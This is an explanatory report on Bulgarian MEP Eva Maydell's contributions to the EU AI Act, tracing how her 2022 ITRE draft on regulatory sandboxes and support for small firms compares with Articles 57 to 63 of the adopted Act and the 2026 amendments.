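# Eva Maydell on regulatory sandboxes, small firms and start-ups under the EU AI Act

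## Eva Maydell's part in making the AI Act

Eva Maydell is a Bulgarian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2014 with the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). In 2022 she drafted the opinion of Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In 2023 she was on the team that negotiated the law's final text with national governments. One of her main concerns was that the Act placed heavy demands on small companies and gave them too little in return. Her chief remedy was the AI regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a firm develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision and guidance, following an agreed plan.

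The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties start in stages, and the EU amended it in 2026, before the most demanding ones took effect.

### The risk tiers, and why one of them matters most to a small firm

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, presents the tiers as a pyramid. The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. High-risk systems come next, followed by systems that carry only transparency duties. For example, anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act leaves the bottom tier, systems with minimal or no risk, unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

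An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and must be checked by an outside body. It can also be intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, school admissions or the work of courts.

Most of the duties then fall on the provider, whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give users instructions, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also run a quality management system. Before any sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that it meets the Act's requirements.

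An eight-person start-up whose app suggests recipes has almost nothing to do under the Act. If it built a tool that ranks job applicants instead, it would have to meet the full list of requirements, most of them before the product earned any money. Much of the cost is also fixed. A technical file takes about the same work for ten customers as for ten thousand, so a large company can spread the expense more widely than a small one. The Commission conceded part of this in Recital 73 of its original proposal, which warned that translating mandatory documents could be a significant cost, notably for smaller operators. Maydell reproduced the recital in the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022).

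EU law counts a firm as a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The AI Act includes start-ups among SMEs.

### What the Commission offered in 2021

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Articles 53 to 55 dealt with sandboxes and small firms. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) shows much of their wording next to the committee's amendments, so it is fairly easy to see what the articles said before Maydell began work on them.

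Article 53 let one or more national authorities, or the European Data Protection Supervisor (the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions), set up a sandbox, but did not oblige them to. A firm in a sandbox would develop, test and validate its system under direct supervision before putting it on the market. The aim was to comply with the Act and any other law that the sandbox covered, and the firm got no exemption from them. The authorities kept their full powers, and the firm stayed liable for harm to others. If testing exposed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm had to reduce that risk at once or stop until it had. The Commission would later set the conditions for entering and leaving a sandbox in an implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts under powers given to it by a law.

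EU privacy law generally restricts the reuse of personal data collected for another purpose. In Article 54, the Commission proposed to allow such reuse inside a sandbox for systems that served a substantial public interest, in fields such as public health, environmental protection and the fight against crime. A start-up selling accounting software would not have qualified. Firms could reuse the data only if anonymised or synthetic data were inadequate, and they had to keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete them afterwards.

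Only Article 55 dealt specifically with small firms. It required member states to give "small-scale providers" and start-ups priority access to sandboxes if they met the entry conditions, to run awareness campaigns for them and, "where appropriate", to open a dedicated channel for their questions. It also required fees for conformity assessment to be reduced in proportion to a firm's size and market. The term "small-scale provider" covered only micro and small enterprises, so an established firm with 100 staff did not qualify. Only providers that used an outside body paid the assessment fees, and in seven of the eight areas of Annex III the proposal let providers assess their own systems.

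Articles 57 to 63 of the adopted Act cover the same matter, with additions. Articles 57 and 58 govern sandboxes, Article 59 covers the use of personal data inside them, and Articles 60 and 61 cover the testing of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside them. Article 62 sets out support measures for small firms, and Article 63 provides a lighter quality management duty, originally for the very smallest firms.

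### Maydell's office

Two committees led Parliament's work on the Act: Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. Their rapporteurs, the members who draft a committee's text and steer it through, were Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. ITRE was one of several other committees that gave opinions. In December 2021, after Parliament had settled a dispute over the committees' roles, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported that ITRE's text would go to the EPP, "as expected", and that Maydell would write it.

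ITRE formally appointed her on 11 January 2022. Her draft is dated 3 March. The committee discussed it on 21 March and adopted the amended opinion in June by 61 votes to 2, with no abstentions. Both votes against came from the Left group, while members from the Greens to the nationalist right voted in favour. Winning so wide a majority meant that the opinion, with its 83 amendments, was the committee's text and no longer hers alone. For example, the committee amended her recital on AI and climate targets, adding a demand that AI systems themselves should use less energy.

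Maydell had set out four aims in the draft. The first was to strengthen measures for innovation, especially sandboxes, with start-ups and SMEs in mind. The second was to adopt an internationally recognised definition of AI and set "high but realistic" standards for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and data. The third was to encourage industry to take up AI by building social trust and clarifying responsibility along the value chain. The fourth was to make the law last by linking it better to the green transition and to changes in industry and technology.

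In 2023 she took on a second role as one of two EPP members on Parliament's negotiating team, according to Wallace and Newman (2023) in *AI investors will shun Europe if rules are so ‘perfect’ they become a burden*, an article for the news agency MLex. The other EPP member was the German lawmaker Axel Voss. Benifei and Tudorache led the team.

Any press description of Maydell as "co-rapporteur" of the AI Act is wrong. The cover of the lead committees' May 2023 report lists Benifei and Tudorache as rapporteurs and Maydell under a separate heading for the opinions of associated committees (European Parliament, 2023). In *Interview with Eva Maydell MEP* (2023), published by EuroTech, a group of European universities, a photo caption calls her "Rapporteur on the AI Act", but the article itself correctly calls her the rapporteur for ITRE.

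### How much an opinion weighs

ITRE called on the two lead committees to take its amendments into account, but its opinion was advisory, so in general they could adopt, rewrite or ignore the amendments.

ITRE was, however, an "associated committee", a status that can carry more than an advisory role. Under Parliament's rules from nearly a decade earlier, a lead committee had to accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote where they fell within the associated committee's exclusive competence (European Parliament, 2013). Parliament kept an associated committee procedure in the 2019–2024 term, as Rule 57 (European Parliament, 2023). Two accounts disagree on whether ITRE had exclusive competence over any part of the AI Act. In March 2022, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) credited only the Legal Affairs Committee with exclusive powers and described ITRE as merely advisory.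 A table in Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023) gives ITRE exclusive competence over Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 55, on SMEs and start-ups. The law firm's account is more detailed and fits better with the associated status that Parliament's own documents confirm.

If Taylor Wessing is right and the 2013 obligation still held, the lead committees had little freedom to refuse ITRE's amendments to Article 55. Maydell's sandbox amendments were to Article 53, which is not in the table, so they had no such protection. The full Parliament could still change even the protected amendments, and the Council, which represents the national governments, did not have to accept them.

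One of Maydell's larger proposals in the draft was to keep general-purpose AI systems outside the Act until someone gave them a specific purpose. The draft had little binding force, and Parliament and the Council instead added a chapter of duties for providers of general-purpose models.

So similarities between her text and the law do not prove that she caused them. On the exemption for scientific research, for example, Maydell told EuroTech that ITRE had been "the first to adopt this language", in June 2022, and that she was glad Parliament had kept it a year later. In the same answer she said that the Council had made similar changes to its text, so the exemption might well have reached the final law without ITRE's text. She had also consulted experts and interested parties while drafting, and they could have taken the same ideas to the governments or to the lead committees.

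A match is better evidence of influence if the wording is distinctive, appears first in an ITRE text and has no counterpart in the Council's version. Maydell could also shape the law through her seat at the negotiations, but these were private, so outsiders can rarely tell who proposed which sentence. She told MLex that she had "pushed very hard" for a new article on sandboxes. This deserves some weight, but it is a politician's account of her own success and cannot settle the matter.

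### From proposal to law

Parliament was slow to start. Its two lead committees held their first joint exchange of views on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission's proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). ITRE adopted its opinion in June 2022. The Council agreed its version in December 2022 and left sandboxes optional. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and wanted to make sandboxes mandatory.

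Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the Act's final text in talks called trilogues. They had held two rounds by mid-September 2023 and reached a deal in December. Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

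### The 2026 amending law

The harmonised standards that the Act relies on were late. These are technical norms that tell a provider in practical terms how to comply. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to meet the law, which helps firms without a legal department most. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

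On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to delay and simplify parts of the Act. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release of that day, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported a provisional agreement with the Council on 7 May and a final vote on 16 June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, more than seven times as many abstentions as in March.

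The final text is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to its footnotes, the Council made its decision on 29 June. The two presidents signed the law on 8 July. Parliament's research service gives the adoption date as 29 May, which conflicts with these dates. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

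In the recitals, the legislators blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The same law gave member states until 2 August 2027 to have a national sandbox running. It also extended several concessions for SMEs to small mid-caps, which exceed the SME limits but are still much smaller than large companies.

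As of December 2026, then, no provider has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements that Maydell wanted to make bearable for small firms.

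## Regulatory sandboxes: what she proposed and what became law

An AI regulatory sandbox is open to providers and to firms that plan to become providers. Each firm first agrees a sandbox plan with the authority that sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable, methods and requirements of the work. ForHumanity's *Europe’s AI Sandboxes* (2023) describes sandboxes as mostly legal constructs.

### What a sandbox is not

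Financial regulators began using sandboxes about ten years ago, and their sandboxes can include waivers. FARI (2025), a Brussels AI institute, notes that authorities may relax requirements in a sandbox, notably by exempting individual firms. On 4 December 2026 the Council, which represents EU governments, announced common principles for sandboxes in general, which can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The Commission had proposed the principles in September, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, called a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

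An AI Act sandbox offers firms help in meeting the Act's requirements and some protection from fines while they do so, but it does not exempt them from those requirements.

In a sandbox, the authority also follows the testing and reports on the results, whereas ordinary regulatory advice, such as an answer from a helpline, is based on the firm's own account of its product.

Article 60 allows a third arrangement, real-world testing outside a sandbox. A firm runs its own test of a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market. It needs approval from the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, and can test for up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. Article 61 requires informed consent from the people involved. The firm gets no exit report and no special protection from fines. A sandbox plan can also include real-world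 testing, but then the authority supervises it.

### One start-up's route through Article 57

Suppose an eight-person start-up in Sofia has built a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Hiring is on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk.

The start-up applies to the authority that runs the national sandbox, either alone or with a customer, such as a supermarket chain that wants to use the tool. Article 58 of the EU AI Act entitles applicants to a decision within three months and SMEs to free access, apart from exceptional costs. Article 62 also gives SMEs priority access.

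The start-up and the authority then agree on a plan, which might be to spend six months testing whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The test requires real CVs, which are personal data, so the data protection authority has to be involved. Article 59 allows firms to reuse personal data in a sandbox, but only in certain public-interest fields, and private hiring is not one of them. The start-up therefore needs another legal basis for using old applications, such as the applicants' consent.

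During testing, the authority explains what the Act requires and helps to identify risks. If, for example, the tool marks down anyone with a gap in employment, which disadvantages mothers most, the start-up has to deal with the problem. If there is no effective remedy, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or the firm's participation.

At the end of a start-up's time in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. On request, it also gives the start-up written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Article 57(7) lets the start-up use both documents to demonstrate compliance. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments, must take the documents "positively into account" to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

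Our start-up would gain less from this because providers of hiring tools assess their own systems, so there is no notified body to speed up. The report would still strengthen the technical file, help in a later inspection and perhaps reassure customers, but it does not certify the tool. Under Parliament's 2023 text, a system that met the requirements on leaving the sandbox would have had a presumption of conformity, but the final Act has no such rule. The presumption would have given providers a strong reason to join. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, lists attractiveness to providers as one of three challenges for these sandboxes.

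Article 57(12) protects the start-up from administrative fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. The start-up would therefore also be protected from privacy fines if the data protection authority was involved in this way. This protection may well be more valuable than the one against AI Act fines, since the Act largely does not apply to development and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

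The start-up remains liable under EU and national law for any damage its experiment causes to others. For example, a job applicant unlawfully rejected because of the test could still sue.

### Maydell's programme of 2022

Maydell saw sandboxes as support that small firms should get "in return for all of the obligations" in the Act, as she put it in the draft that the European Parliament published in March 2022. She also worried that if each country ran sandboxes on its own terms, firms could shop around for the most lenient regulator, a practice she called "cross-border" arbitrage.

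Her solution was for the Commission to establish sandboxes together with national authorities or the European Data Protection Supervisor, and to help supervise them. The Commission would also have to set up an EU AI Regulatory Sandboxing Programme, to which all the sandboxes would belong. A new Annex IXa described the programme in eight points.

Participants, especially small ones, would get "pre-deployment services", such as preliminary registration of their system and research support for compliance. They would also get access to EU testing facilities, help with standards and certification, a social platform, contact databases, a portal for tenders and grants, and lists of investors. Maydell expected the help with standards and certification to benefit mainly SMEs and start-ups, which cannot spend as much on compliance as large companies.

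The programme would later run two types of sandbox. "Physical" sandboxes would take AI built into products or services, such as a surgical robot, and "cyber" sandboxes would take stand-alone software, such as the CV tool. She reasoned that separating them would save resources and expertise, because some tests need a site or an on-the-spot demonstration, while others need only software and a shared virtual environment.

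Another aim was "compliance by design", meaning that a firm would build the Act's requirements into its system from the start. To make this possible, the programme would help develop software for testing and benchmarking AI systems. Digital Innovation Hubs, existing centres that help firms adopt digital technology, would provide a contact point for questions to the authorities.

The Commission would start each phase of the programme only after the previous one had succeeded, and would assess cost-effectiveness in its annual report. This was sensible, but Maydell did not define success in the annex, and she set no budget or target for the number of firms.

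The draft was also ambiguous about who would be in charge. Maydell described the programme in her justification as "centrally run by the Commission", but the amendments gave the Commission a "complementary role". Countries with sandbox experience could build on it, and the others could ask for technical help and resources.

### How the committee softened the Commission's role

ITRE kept the programme but reduced the Commission's part in it. Under Maydell's draft, the Commission would establish sandboxes "in collaboration with" national authorities, whereas under the opinion that the European Parliament published in June 2022, national authorities would establish them in collaboration with the Commission. ITRE made the same reversal in the paragraph on involving data protection authorities.

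Other edits had a similar effect. Maydell wanted the authorities to coordinate within the Commission's programme, but the committee moved this coordination to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where national authorities sit. It renamed the programme a "work programme". Under another of its changes, the Commission would help member states develop and manage physical and cyber sandboxes instead of doing so itself.

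The committee left one sentence unchanged, whether by oversight or by choice. Both versions make "the Commission in collaboration with the competent authorities" responsible for supervising and guiding firms. A national authority would therefore have set up the sandbox but had only a secondary role in supervising it.

ITRE also asked for transparent and competitive entry criteria and for help with assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, the environment and society. Its most important addition was Recital 72a, which called for sandboxes to become obligatory "as a next step". Maydell's draft had placed no such duty on member states. A recital explains a law and is not binding by itself, but this one was an early sign that Parliament was moving towards mandatory sandboxes.

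### From Annex IXa to Articles 57 and 58

Parliament's June 2023 text added Article 53a, on how sandboxes should work. Parliament also won its argument with the Council over making sandboxes mandatory. Article 57(1) of the adopted Act requires every member state to have at least one national sandbox, though countries can set one up jointly. ITRE and the two lead committees deserve more of the credit than Maydell's own draft, although as rapporteur she may have contributed to Recital 72a.

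Her clearest influence on the law is in its detailed wording. Annex IXa called for tools and infrastructure for "testing, benchmarking, assessing and explaining dimensions of AI systems", such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 58(2)(i) uses the same four verbs in the same order, followed by the same three examples. ITRE had added minimising risks to "fundamental rights, environment and the society at large". Parliament's Article 53a kept the addition, but the final Act left out the environment.

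Article 58(3) resembles the annex's list of services, including "pre-deployment services", "other value-adding services", help with standardisation documents and certification, testing facilities, innovation hubs and centres of excellence. But it is weaker, because in both ITRE texts participants "are granted access" to the services, whereas under the Act authorities should direct firms to them "where relevant". The Act omits the earlier preliminary registration, social platform, contact databases, tender portal and investor lists.

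A third match is in Article 57(17), which requires the Commission to create a single online interface for sandboxes. Firms can use it to ask the authorities questions and seek "non-binding guidance on the conformity of innovative products, services" and business models that use AI. Maydell had used the same phrase for her proposed contact point. She had also asked the Commission to "proactively coordinate" with national and local authorities, and the Act repeats this for national authorities.

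All three passages appeared in her draft nine months before the Council agreed its text, which contains nothing close to any of them. The wording is too distinctive for its appearance in the law to be a coincidence. Someone outside Parliament may have suggested it to her, but it clearly entered the law through her annex.

| Element | Outcome | In the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission helps to establish and supervise all sandboxes | Dropped | National authorities run them; the Data Protection Supervisor can run one for EU bodies |
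| Technical help for less experienced countries | Changed | The Commission "may" provide support, advice and tools |
| EU-wide sandboxing programme | Dropped | The Commission sets common rules instead |
| Services for participants | Changed | A shorter list, and referral in place of guaranteed access |
| Physical and cyber sandboxes | Dropped | A recital allows physical, digital or hybrid sandboxes |
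| Contact point for questions | Changed | A Commission interface, not the innovation hubs |
| Compliance by design | Changed | Early guidance on the requirements, without the term |
| Testing and benchmarking tools | Kept | Almost the same wording |
| Phased rollout | Dropped | One deadline for every country |
| Cost-effectiveness review | Dropped | Annual reports, which the Commission had already proposed |

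Several important features came from elsewhere. Maydell and ITRE did not amend the paragraph on liability, and the protection from fines appeared in both the Council's text and Parliament's. The exit report, the written proof and most of the Act's definition of a sandbox were in the Council's text. The Council also wanted national authorities to have flexibility, which Article 58(2)(c) protects "to the best extent possible". That flexibility fits poorly with Maydell's wish for uniform practice.

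Maydell told Wallace and Newman that she had "pushed very hard" for a new sandbox article, probably Article 53a, since Article 53 was the Commission's own. She said it would help smaller companies to innovate and "bring their AI products to the market faster". The texts partly support her account. Article 53a drew heavily on Annex IXa for tools and services, but its additions included a three-month limit for decisions, free access for SMEs and mutual recognition of sandbox participation across the EU. Maydell or someone else may have secured these additions in Parliament's internal negotiations.

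### Where Articles 59 to 61 came from

Article 59, on reusing personal data in a sandbox, was Article 54 in the Commission's proposal. Lawmakers later changed the list of public-interest fields, adding energy, transport and public services, among others. ITRE did not amend Article 54. It did amend Recital 72, but left the sentence on data reuse as the Commission had written it.

Article 60, on real-world testing outside sandboxes, and Article 61, on informed consent, came from the Council. They were Articles 54a and 54b in its December 2022 text, and neither Maydell's draft nor the ITRE opinion has anything similar. Parliament's 2023 text also had an Article 54a, but it was about promoting AI research with social and environmental benefits.

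### The Commission's rules, still unfinished

Articles 57 and 58 leave much of the practical detail to an implementing act by the Commission. The act must cover who can enter a sandbox, how firms apply, take part and leave, and on what terms. Decisions within three months and free access for SMEs also depend on the act, because Article 58(2) sets them as requirements for it. Parliament had wanted a delegated act, a type of rule that it can veto. With an implementing act, a committee of national representatives votes on the Commission's draft instead.

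The European Commission released a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in late 2025. It gives SMEs priority and free participation and lets authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation on Artificial Intelligence Regulatory*. That page lists 30 December 2025 as the closing date for comments, but a notice in the Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* lists 13 January 2026, so the Commission presumably extended the deadline.

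The European Data Protection Supervisor commented on the draft in March 2026 and described its aim as common rules for every sandbox under Article 57 (EDPS (2026)). The Commission had not adopted it by 1 April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), and appears not to have done so by early December. The same briefing warns that some national authorities may have far fewer resources than others, and that providers might seek out the less strict sandboxes. Maydell had used the same argument for central coordination four years earlier.

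### What the 2026 amending law changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to August 2027. It also widened the scope of the Commission's implementing act, which must now cover the governance of sandboxes, including the role of data protection authorities and cooperation between countries. The title of the 2025 draft does not mention governance, so the Commission may have had to revise the text.

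The law removes some paperwork for firms by making the plan for any real-world testing in a sandbox project part of the sandbox plan. Article 60, which covers real-world testing outside sandboxes, used to apply only to the uses listed in Annex III, but now also applies to AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety rules.

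Article 57(3a) is the change closest to Maydell's programme. It allows the AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act, to set up a sandbox at EU level, with priority access for SMEs and small mid-caps. According to CMS, a law firm, the earlier proposal was for an EU sandbox that the AI Office would run from 2028. The final provision sets no date and lets the AI Office decide whether to set one up.

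The EU sandbox would also be much narrower than her programme, because it would be open only to systems covered by Article 75(1). According to the recitals, the AI Office's exclusive powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or group developed both, with some exceptions. A start-up that built its CV tool on another company's model would normally have to use its national sandbox. Few small firms train their own general-purpose models, so priority access to the EU sandbox is likely to help only a few of them.

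National authorities, the Data Protection Supervisor and the AI Office may now also support joint sandboxes, including in different sectors, and exchange best practices. This brings back some of the European cooperation Maydell wanted, but makes it optional. Her amendment would have required the Commission to establish the programme.

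## Relief and support for small firms: what she proposed and what became law

Maydell proposed measures to reduce small firms' duties, lower their compliance costs and give them a say in the detailed rules. Those on costs and representation mostly ended up in Article 62. The lighter duties are in other parts of the Act, and she contributed less to them than her draft might suggest.

### Who counts as small

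The Commission's 2021 proposal offered support to "small-scale providers", a term that left out medium-sized firms. Maydell replaced it with "SMEs and start-ups" in Article 55, and ITRE kept her change. Article 62 of the Act covers "SMEs, including start-ups". The Council's own text made much the same change, so the change might well have happened without her.

Her influence is easier to see in Recital 143 of the Act. She wrote that medium-sized firms "may sometimes lack the legal resources and training necessary" to understand and comply with the law. ITRE limited the point to firms that had recently outgrown the small category. The recital includes both her phrase and the committee's limit. The limit is slightly odd, because Article 62 already covers all medium-sized firms.

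### Article 62, line by line

The table compares the Act with Maydell's draft and ITRE's opinion, which the European Parliament published in March and June 2022 respectively.

| Measure | Maydell's draft | ITRE's opinion | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access to sandboxes | All SMEs and start-ups | Only those established in the EU | SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU |
| Training | Awareness-raising and digital skills | The same | Awareness-raising and training, also for local authorities |
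| Guidance | A dedicated channel and existing ones, both "where appropriate" | Existing channels, and new ones where appropriate | As in ITRE's opinion |
| Standard-setting | Member states encourage SMEs to take part | Adds other stakeholders | As in ITRE's opinion |
| Assessment fees | Lower according to size, market size and market demand | Adds stage of development | Lower according to size, market size and "other relevant indicators" |
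| Review of compliance costs | Regular, by the Commission | Adds duties to lower costs and report | Only in a recital |
| Funding for compliance | Existing funds redirected to SMEs | Dropped | None |
| Templates, information platform, campaigns | None | None | Duties of the AI Office |

The final Act weakened ITRE's condition that a firm be established in the EU. Under the wording in activemind.legal's *Article 62*, a branch is enough for priority, and other SMEs that meet the entry criteria must still be allowed in. An American start-up with a branch in Dublin would get priority, while one without a branch could still apply.

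Maydell wanted governments to give guidance through bodies that already dealt with firms, such as data protection agencies, Digital Innovation Hubs and the response teams of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ITRE moved the names to a recital. Article 62 doesn't name them, but it requires governments to use existing channels and to create new ones where appropriate.

ITRE influenced this instruction and the line on standard-setting more than any other part of the article, because the Council's text had neither. Parliament's 2023 position followed ITRE's version of Article 55 almost word for word, as one would expect if Taylor Wessing is right that the committee had exclusive competence over it.

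The AI Office's duties in the last row came from the Council, which had originally given them to the Commission as a whole. The single information platform and a service desk opened in October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025).

The most important loss was a binding review of compliance costs. ITRE had strengthened Maydell's proposal by also requiring the Commission to work with governments to lower the costs and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. In the final Act, the review appears only in Recital 143, so the Commission has no legal duty to carry it out, although the online guide artificialintelligenceact.eu, run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists it among the Act's measures for SMEs. Article 112 requires the Commission's periodic evaluations to cover how many firms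 enter the market and how many of them are SMEs, but this would show little about their compliance costs.

### A say in the rules

Maydell argued that SMEs are under-represented in the bodies that write technical standards, so the standards are more likely to be unworkable for small firms.

As printed, her amendment to Article 40 replaced the paragraph that gives standards their legal effect with a sentence about SME participation. This was surely a slip, since small firms would have lost the most from it. ITRE kept the original paragraph and put SME participation in a new one. It also told the Commission to direct EU money towards making that participation effective. The Act calls for balanced representation and effective participation in standard-setting, but does not require the Commission to fund this.

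Maydell also wanted the European Artificial Intelligence Board to be able to invite SMEs and start-ups to its meetings "where appropriate". ITRE instead proposed a permanent advisory council, with one representative attending the Board. The Act set up a similar body, the advisory forum, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, SMEs must have a place on it. A guaranteed place is firmer than an occasional invitation, but the forum only gives advice.

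### The cost estimate in her draft

To justify the cost review, Maydell cited figures from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The European Parliament printed them with stray zeros: "6 000 - 7 0000 EUR" for compliance, "3 5000 - 7 500 EUR" for assessment by a notified body, and a total of "9 500 - 14 5000 EUR". The totals add up if the intended figures were €7,000, €3,500 and €14,500. But the Commission's own range for assessment was €3,000 to €7,500, so the total should start at €9,000, not €9,500.

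The Commission calculated the amounts per system, for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000. Maydell presented them as costs for SMEs, which makes them look like costs per firm. Compliance and assessment together would add roughly 5% to 9% to the cost of each system. A firm with three high-risk products would pay more than a firm with one, although it could reuse some of the work.

The total includes a notified body's fee, which many providers would not have to pay. The Sofia start-up would assess its own CV-ranking tool, which leaves a cost of €6,000 to €7,000.

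The estimate also leaves out a lot. Maydell warned that consultants, internal work and audits could push the cost up. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost a customer using the system another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The largest omission is the quality management system, the set of written procedures and responsibilities that Article 17 requires. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting one up from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Many established manufacturers already have such a system and would only need to adapt it, but an eight-person software start-up probably would not have one.

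### Article 63 and the quality management system

For a very small firm, relief from Article 17 could be worth more than any discount on fees, and Article 63 offers some relief. Its original wording, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 63 AI Act Derogations for specific operators*, let microenterprises comply with certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. A microenterprise has fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements qualify.

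Neither Maydell's draft nor ITRE's opinion contains anything like this provision, which came from the Council. The Council's December 2022 text had an Article 55a with the same title, "Derogations for specific operators", which would have exempted microenterprises from Article 17 altogether. The negotiators replaced the exemption with a simplified version of the duty.

The 2026 amending law opened Article 63 to all SMEs, so a firm with 200 staff can now use it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 63*, keeps two limits. The firm must still meet the other high-risk requirements, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. It must also have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Under EU rules, another company with a stake of 25% or more usually counts as a partner, though there are exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds. If a supermarket chain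 bought 30% of the start-up that makes the CV tool, the start-up would lose the concession.

### Simpler documentation

ITRE's opinion had 83 amendments, down from 126 in Maydell's draft, and it dropped most of her proposals to lighten small firms' duties. Article 11 requires every provider to draw up technical documentation for its system, following a long list in Annex IV. Maydell thought the list could be "too cumbersome" for some firms, so one of the dropped proposals would have let SMEs and start-ups submit "any equivalent documentation meeting the same objectives" if the national authority approved.

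ITRE's opinion does not mention this, but the same phrase appeared in both the Council's 2022 text and Parliament's 2023 position. It may have started in the Council, since other parts of her draft closely follow the Council's working papers. The final Act instead lets SMEs provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept.

The form gives firms less freedom than Maydell's version, but it is probably safer for them, because under her version a start-up could have written a complete file and then learned that the authority did not consider it equivalent.

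She also wanted to let companies reuse procedures they had set up under other laws, such as privacy and cybersecurity laws, and said this would especially help SMEs. ITRE agreed. The Act allows something similar for risk and quality management, but mainly for firms that already need such procedures under other EU laws, so a young software company is less likely to benefit than a maker of medical devices.

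Some of her changes would have helped firms of any size. The Commission wanted training data to be "free of errors and complete", which Maydell called unfeasible. She proposed a "best efforts" standard instead, and ITRE kept the idea. The Act uses the Council's wording, which requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

### Fines, and a month's grace

Maydell wanted authorities to consider a firm's size and annual turnover when setting a fine, and Article 99 lists both. She also wanted to move breaches of the data rules out of the highest category of fines, where the Commission had placed them alongside banned practices, and the Act does this. ITRE's opinion does not cover fines, so neither change reached the law through the committee.

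The Act's most valuable concession on fines, a lower maximum for SMEs, was not in Maydell's draft. The idea came from the Council, which had proposed smaller percentages for them. For breaches of the high-risk rules, the Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for SMEs the maximum is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks a fine of at most €30,000 instead of €15 million.

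One of Maydell's proposals would have given an SME or start-up that supplied incomplete information to an authority a month to provide the rest before any fine, unless national law set a different period. ITRE left this out and the Act has no equivalent. An authority can still choose to give a firm more time, but the firm has no right to it. The omission is a pity, because a small firm without a lawyer can easily leave something out by mistake, and the grace period would not have protected firms that supplied false information.

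### Who was first with the research exemption?

Maydell's draft excluded research and development from the Act as long as it did not lead to placing a system on the market or putting it into service. ITRE narrowed this to "research activities", added that they must not violate fundamental rights, and separately exempted systems built solely for scientific research in the general interest of the EU. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

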